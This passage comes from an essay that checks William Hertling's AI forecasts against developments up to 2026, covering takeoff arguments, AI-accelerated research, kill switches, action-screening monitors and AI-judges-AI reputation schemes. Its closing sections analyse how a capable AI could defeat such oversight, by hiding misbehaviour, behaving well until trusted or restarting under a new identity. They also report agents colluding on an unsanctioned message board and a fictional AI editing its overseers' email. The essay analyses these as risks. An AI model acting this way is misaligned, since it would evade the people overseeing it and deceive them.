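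AI companies got around much of this slowdown by buying more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Hertling had kept supercomputers out of his spreadsheet because ordinary people couldn't experiment with them, so it left out the kind of computing that would grow fastest.

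### Garage or military lab?

Well before he and Danaylov discussed the garage and the military lab, Hertling argued for hobbyists at SXSW, where a roboticist on the panel disagreed. In *The Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Is Open*, an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Hertling recalls the roboticist saying that only highly intelligent people working on obscure mathematics could solve AI's problems, and that progress would continue through small, hard-won improvements in very narrow fields.

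Hertling replied that the editors of *Encyclopedia Britannica* would have said much the same about their business before Wikipedia appeared. In *How To Predict The Future*, he added that hobbyists were building drone autopilots for $500 that had once cost $20,000 and required a research lab. More than 100,000 people had registered for Stanford's free AI course. He argued that an invention becomes possible when the hardware is good enough, and inevitable when enough people own that hardware, because one of them is bound to make it.

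The Wikipedia comparison has a weakness, because volunteers with ordinary computers can split an encyclopedia into millions of small articles, while training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive chips working together on one job. Oddly, Hertling also named Wikipedia as an invention his method couldn't have predicted, since having the hardware didn't help anyone think of the idea.

Hertling was right about investment, however. Naam had argued that companies had little reason to pay for a sentient AI, because nobody wants a car with its own opinions about where to go. Hertling answered that billions of dollars were already going into AGI, and that people would want a car with enough initiative to find a better route. Investment has since grown far beyond what someone working in a garage could afford. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre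 costs $38 billion up front. As of 2026, companies build the most advanced AI, so neither side of Danaylov's question has turned out to be right.

Hobbyists do get the results fairly quickly through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed the best open models four months behind the leading closed ones, and in October it placed them six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder to train for. Open-weight models also come from laboratories, though ones with far smaller budgets than the leaders, as *What comes next with open models* points out.

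In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin extrapolated the trend in the gap between open models and the frontier, and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that date, the best open models were still some months behind.

Hertling had in mind something closer to what hobbyists can do with a finished model. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a 16-year-old who solved mathematical conjectures with an AI pipeline she ran from her laptop, which the roboticist also did not foresee.

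### The forecasts in 2026

Hertling's clearest forecasting error was about hard drives. In about 2006, he plotted the capacity of magnetic and flash drives, projected that flash would overtake magnetic in 2016, and forecast that manufacturers would make the last magnetic drive that year. He later changed the date to 2020, but manufacturers are still making magnetic drives in 2026. Flash drives did overtake magnetic ones in capacity at about the time he expected, but magnetic drives stayed cheaper per terabyte, which matters more to people who store huge amounts of data.

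His forecast about Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!* champion, was more accurate. Watson ran on $3 million of hardware with 2,880 processing cores. Hertling expected personal computers to match it by about 2025, and hundreds of thousands of enthusiasts to build an open-source equivalent. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models from a year or less earlier. Those models can answer trivia questions, write software and hold a conversation, so in practice the forecast came true. However, they run on graphics chips, which his processor trend did not include, and enthusiasts mostly downloaded models built by companies instead of building their own.

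In a 2014 post, Hertling predicted that closet-sized data centres would replace the massive ones of the day in twenty years. His computers had shrunk by about 19% a year since 1986, so he expected one in the early 2030s to be the size of a stick of gum and 2,000 times as powerful. His living room would hold 100,000 of them, which he said would equal two million computers from 2014, or roughly all of Google's. But 100,000 times 2,000 is 200 million, so by his assumptions the room would hold about a hundred times Google's 2014 computing power, and a closet would be more than enough to match it.

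The 2034 deadline is still eight years away, but data centres have been getting bigger. Hertling asked how much space the computing of 2014 would need by then, and that space may well shrink as he expected. He didn't allow for people finding uses for vastly more computing.

He made a similar slip in forecasting that a computer small enough to implant in the brain would exist by 2030. He wanted a cube a quarter of an inch on each side, or about 0.016 cubic inches. His table gives 0.12 cubic inches for 2030, a cube nearly half an inch on each side, and doesn't reach the size he wanted until almost 2040.

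Human-level AI is harder to score, partly because the meaning of "AGI" has shifted, as George Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived" with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests.

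AI can also do some intellectual work that no person had managed. In November, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, although VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda. The same month, Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

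If human-level AI has to do the full range of human intellectual work, it had not arrived by 2024 or 2025, and the office test suggests it still hasn't. But the early part of Hertling's range now looks far better than the fifty years most people expected at another panel he attended, or the hundred years he conceded Naam might be right about. His full range was never a very risky prediction, because it can't be proved wrong until 2050.

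## How fast AI would advance, and whether disaster is plausible

People who agree on when human-level AI will arrive can still disagree about how fast it would advance afterward. In a hard takeoff, society would have weeks at most to react, while a soft takeoff would leave years or decades to use AI, study it and perhaps regulate it.

Naam and Hertling argued about this online in February 2014, after Danaylov had recorded the interview but before he released it. Naam wrote two guest posts on Charles Stross's blog, and Hertling replied on his own blog. Both rejected a hard takeoff, for different reasons, but they reached opposite conclusions about the singularity.

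### Naam's sum

Naam pointed out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s. Simulating molecules is still hard, though, because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, it grows with the square of the size. Naam supposed that designing a mind might be similar, and imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it.

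If the team's intelligence is 1, the AI's is 2. The AI can do twice as much design work as the team did, but under the square rule that gets it only √2 times as far. Its successor's intelligence is therefore 2 × √2, or 2.83, a gain of 41%. The next generation gains 19% and the one after that 9%. Together, the gains multiply to 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2, so the AI doubles its intelligence once and then levels off.

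In Naam's first, more pessimistic version, as Gwern quotes it, the AI could only design a successor "70% as intelligent as itself". This overlooked that the team had already built something twice as intelligent as itself. Naam's revised figures still rule out a takeoff, but they depend heavily on using the square, as the same calculation with other powers shows.

| Difficulty grows with intelligence to the power of | First gain | Second gain | Total improvement |
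|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 8% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 41% | 19% | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 59% | 36% | 4 times |
| 1.1 | 88% | 77% | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | No limit |

Naam accepted that a takeoff could happen if the difficulty grew almost linearly. But he had no measurement of how the difficulty grows for minds, and molecules are a weak guide.

He also assumed that every generation gets the same amount of time and no extra help. An AI that spends longer on its successor, or works on it in several copies, can get past the ceiling. Under the square rule, each doubling of intelligence takes four times the work of the last, but the AI doing the work is only twice as capable, so each doubling takes twice as long. Doubling the number of copies each time would cancel the slowdown if the copies could share the work perfectly. If the number of copies grew faster than that, progress would accelerate.

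Naam's example was Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors help design the next ones, yet the time per doubling has stayed roughly constant, and keeping that pace has taken growing effort. In a summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper "Against the singularity hypothesis", Riley Harris cites an estimate that research productivity in chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Intel's example is good evidence that improvements get harder, but it is less useful as a model of AI improving itself, because cheaper AI gives its owner more AI researchers, while a faster chip doesn't give Intel more engineers.

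### A thousand ideas at twelve hours each

Hertling agreed with Naam about increasing difficulty and added the practical objection that an AI improving itself has to test its ideas. He assumed 1,000 ideas, each needing 10 hours of training, an hour to check whether it helped, and another hour to check that it hadn't damaged anything else. Testing them one at a time would take 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years, for one round of improvements.

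Hertling said there would be little room to speed up the work by testing many ideas at once, because the first AI would need 10,000 computers just to run. Finishing the round in five days would take a hundred such clusters, or a million computers.

But he also expected the same AI to need only 100 computers ten years later. The original 10,000 could then test 100 ideas at a time, and the round would again take five days. By his own figures, his argument against a hard takeoff no longer holds about ten years after the first AI. He could reply that the AI would have grown by then and would still fill all its computers, but then it wouldn't spread as he predicted.

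But extra chips can't fully replace extra time, as Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI chooses experiments. More chips let a researcher run more tests at once, but using each result to design the next test takes time. If fifty of Hertling's tests each depended on the result of the one before, they would take 25 days on any number of computers. So parallel testing removes the 1.4 years if the ideas are mostly independent, and hardly helps if each idea depends on the last. Real research is somewhere in between, so Hertling's figure is best treated as an upper limit for his example.

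The speed of AI progress also depends on how much one round achieves, which he didn't estimate. If a round made the AI ten times more capable, even 1.4 years would be alarmingly fast.

### Many copies of one mind

Hertling disagreed with Naam about whether AI has to become vastly more intelligent to put the future beyond human control. He used the example of chess, which perhaps a few thousand people play extremely well. Millions of computers can run a program that beats them all, so most of the world's chess ability is already in machines.

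He expected the same of human-level AI. After twenty years, the owner of the original 10,000 computers could run 10,000 copies, or one copy up to 10,000 times faster. At that top speed, the copy would do a year of thinking in under an hour. Hertling described the result as a civilisation of essentially alien minds sharing the planet with people. He thought their speed, numbers and different motives would probably be enough to end human control of the future, even without an intelligence explosion.

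A weakness of the chess example is that a thousand copies of a program can play a thousand games but don't play any one of them better. Copies would let AI do an enormous amount of work, but they wouldn't necessarily solve a problem the original couldn't. They would also make the same mistakes. Still, people can lose control of something no more intelligent than they are if there is too much of it to supervise.

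The twenty-year figure depends on hardware continuing to improve. SelfAwarePatterns' *Hertling says singularity closer than appears, and a brief comment*, a blog post from the same month, objected that such growth follows an S-curve, steep for a while and then flat, and that silicon was likely to reach its limits around 2020. At the slower rates that AI Impacts measured, a 10,000-fold improvement would take 40 to 64 years. But Hertling may have been right about the spread of AI because of something he left out, which is that better software can also reduce the hardware an AI needs. If costs keep falling 3.2-fold a year, the lower of the two estimates in *The Price of Progress*, the same improvement would take just under eight years.

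Part of the disagreement is over what "singularity" means. Naam fully believed that people could build digital minds, and thought their arrival would be "a pretty tremendous thing", but he reserved "singularity" for something like dividing by zero. Hertling defined it more loosely, so a slow takeover by millions of ordinary AIs would also count.

### Naam's three doubts

Naam also doubted that anyone would build a sentient AI soon, because nobody knew how, nobody had a reason to, and the ethical problems would put people off.

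On the first, besides his comparison with early aviation, Hertling said that nature had evolved sentience without any theory of how to do it. That shows a mind can arise without a designer, but not that one will arise soon. Naam's doubt still holds for sentience but has held up poorly for ability, since companies have built AI that writes software and proves theorems without settling what sentience is.

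On the second, their positions were closer than they seemed. Naam expected high demand for an AI secretary that could follow complex instructions, but thought customers would be happy with the appearance of a mind. Hertling mentioned lonely elderly people, artificial psychologists and customer service agents that have to please the customer while controlling costs. More than half of one conference audience had told him they would want Data, the android from *Star Trek*, as a friend. But he concluded only that such products need "at least the semblance of opinions", which Naam had already accepted.

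Naam was right that customers don't need sentient AI, but AI can do harm without being sentient. The io9 writer George Dvorsky made this point to Naam in their written debate, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* He thought the real threat was a growing population of narrow but powerful systems competing for resources too fast for people to follow.

The third doubt was that investors and universities would avoid AI because of awkward questions, such as whether turning off a sentient AI would be murder, or whether it could ask for privacy or the vote. Hertling replied that ethical problems hadn't stopped anyone from building nuclear bombs or the internal combustion engine. So far, events have supported him. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, mentions a call by the company's chief executive for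 a coordinated slowdown, and also that AI is automating more and more of the work of building its successors.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Naam and Hertling had to guess how an AI would improve AI, and there are now measurements. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time. That is three times the 10,000 copies that Hertling's first AI would have needed twenty years to reach, though these agents fall short of his human-level AI.

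The 26% is the company's own figure, and leading a quarter of the work doesn't mean the work goes a quarter faster. A better measure is how quickly the models improve. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

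A doubling is a lot, but it is far from a hard takeoff. A takeoff depends on whether the speed-up itself keeps growing, and *TasteVal* is the most striking evidence on this. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems, the same coding agent to run their experiments, and 40 hours on one powerful chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert results with less than half the computing time, a 2.3-fold advantage (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An equally efficient tester would finish Hertling's 500-day round in about seven months. The models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

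But the quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, without accelerating, even though models now reach good answers much faster. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for ideas with a component not found in the literature, and found none in 540 of the models' submissions. The experts' submissions had none either, so this may reflect the small, tidy tasks as much as the models. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, as it usually is in real research, the models' efficiency roughly halved.

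Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, found less evidence of judgement. Six models proposed 415 experiments based on seven recent papers and ranked them. Their top-ranked choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks would, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than whichever experiment the model wrote down first.

Whether this leads to an explosion depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the problems get harder. *the ai explosion might never happen* describes a loop in which better software lets the same chips do more research, which produces better software. If the returns are high enough, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If they are too low, each takes longer, as in Naam's calculation. Thorstad adds that a single slow step can hold back everything else. If AI did nine-tenths of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed,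 research would go only ten times faster overall.

A commenter on Harris's summary gave the best reply to both Thorstad and Naam. In standard economic models, growth can accelerate even when ideas get much harder to find, as long as AI can do most of the work and its output pays for more AI workers. Another commenter objected that these models describe economies and don't show that AI becomes intelligent enough to overpower people. Hertling's scenario largely avoids this objection, since it requires AI workers but not AI that is smarter than people.

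The evidence suggests a faster takeoff than the soft one Hertling described, though there is no sign yet of one that takes only weeks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concludes that AI able to design its own successor without help does not exist yet and is not inevitable, but could arrive before most institutions are ready. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, so waiting for proof may not work.

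### Is an AI apocalypse plausible?

Danaylov asked Hertling about this in the interview. In his reply to Naam, Hertling gave two examples of what could go wrong. An AI whose motives differed from people's might decide that people would be happier and less destructive if it drugged them all. Or an AI might crash and take down the entire electrical grid.

The grid failure is much easier to believe than the scenario in which an AI drugs people, because it needs no motive and hardly any intelligence, only an unreliable program in an important place. It would be a disaster but hardly an apocalypse, since engineers could restore the grid, and they can prepare by keeping parts of it separate and able to run by hand. The drugging could be permanent, because an AI whose goal led it to drug people would try to stop them from undoing it. But that scenario requires a badly chosen goal, the power to carry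 it out worldwide, and nobody able to intervene in time. Many copies of the AI or a fast takeoff would make the last two more likely.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a route to disaster that Hertling's examples lack. If AI designs its own successors, one AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all the later ones. Self-improvement would also probably speed up new capabilities more than the safety research meant to control them. As a rough indication of the starting balance between the two, about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, although the company counted work that served both purposes as capability work.

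An apocalypse is therefore plausible in the sense that each step could happen, but it is well short of likely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Hertling's main complaint about Naam was that calling the singularity distant discourages people from preparing for it. That isn't a reason to believe the singularity is close, because a forecast can be inconvenient and still be correct. Naam is also a counterexample to the complaint, since he told Dvorsky that the risks grow as technology gets more powerful and wanted societies to become more resilient. Cheap gene sequencing, for example, helps terrorists but also helps doctors identify a new virus quickly.

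Hertling's weaker claim is harder to dismiss. He asked people only to accept the singularity as "a modest possibility", which he thought was enough to justify spending on safety. A small chance of permanently losing control does justify some preparation, and institutions take years to build. How much preparation it justifies depends on the size of the chance. Hertling compared the question to the Drake equation for alien civilisations, in which nobody knows the values.

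### Turning off the internet

Danaylov listed a kill switch for the internet as one of the topics for the 2015 interview. Such a switch would stop a program from spreading and from reaching the machines it controls elsewhere, even if nobody understood the program.

The switch would also cut off hospitals, payments and the engineers trying to fix the problem. Whoever held it would hesitate, especially early on, when the evidence was weak and the switch would do the most good. A program like ELOPe, which edits its overseers' email, could keep the evidence from reaching them. Dvorsky doubted technical countermeasures in general, because a superintelligent AI could hack them or turn them to its own use, and a switch that could disconnect everyone would be a tempting target.

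A kill switch could also provoke an attack, as new restrictions do in *The Turing Exception*. Hertling's plot is a good argument for keeping such a switch narrow, so that it poses little threat to an AI that behaves well.

Anthropic's system is closer to that. It screens every action before the company's agents carry it out. In August 2026, it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Mistakes in such screening do little damage, so the company can use it constantly. It works only on agents that stay on the company's systems, and only on harm it can detect.

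### AIs that judge one another

In *The Last Firewall*, AIs keep each other in line by rating one another. This approach is attractive because people can't watch 30,000 agents, let alone millions, while other AIs can work as fast as the agents they monitor.

Reputation is a good deterrent for weak AIs but not for the strongest ones. Suppose an AI would gain G by misbehaving, would lose V if its reputation collapsed, and has a probability p of getting caught. The AI gains more than it expects to lose when G is greater than p × V. A more capable AI can hide better, which lowers p, and accomplish more, which raises G. If it can seize enough power that it no longer needs anyone's cooperation, it would lose little from a bad reputation, so V is small.

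An AI could also behave perfectly until its rating gave it access to something worth betraying people for, or it could abandon an identity with a bad rating and start again as a new copy. Hertling's Institute licenses every AI, which makes starting again harder, but to prevent it the Institute would have to control every computer that can run an AI.

The judges also might not be independent, because copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots and perhaps its aims. They could then approve of the conduct people most want to prevent. METR found roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents using an unsanctioned message board. These agents had many chances to report one another, but they used the board to talk among themselves.
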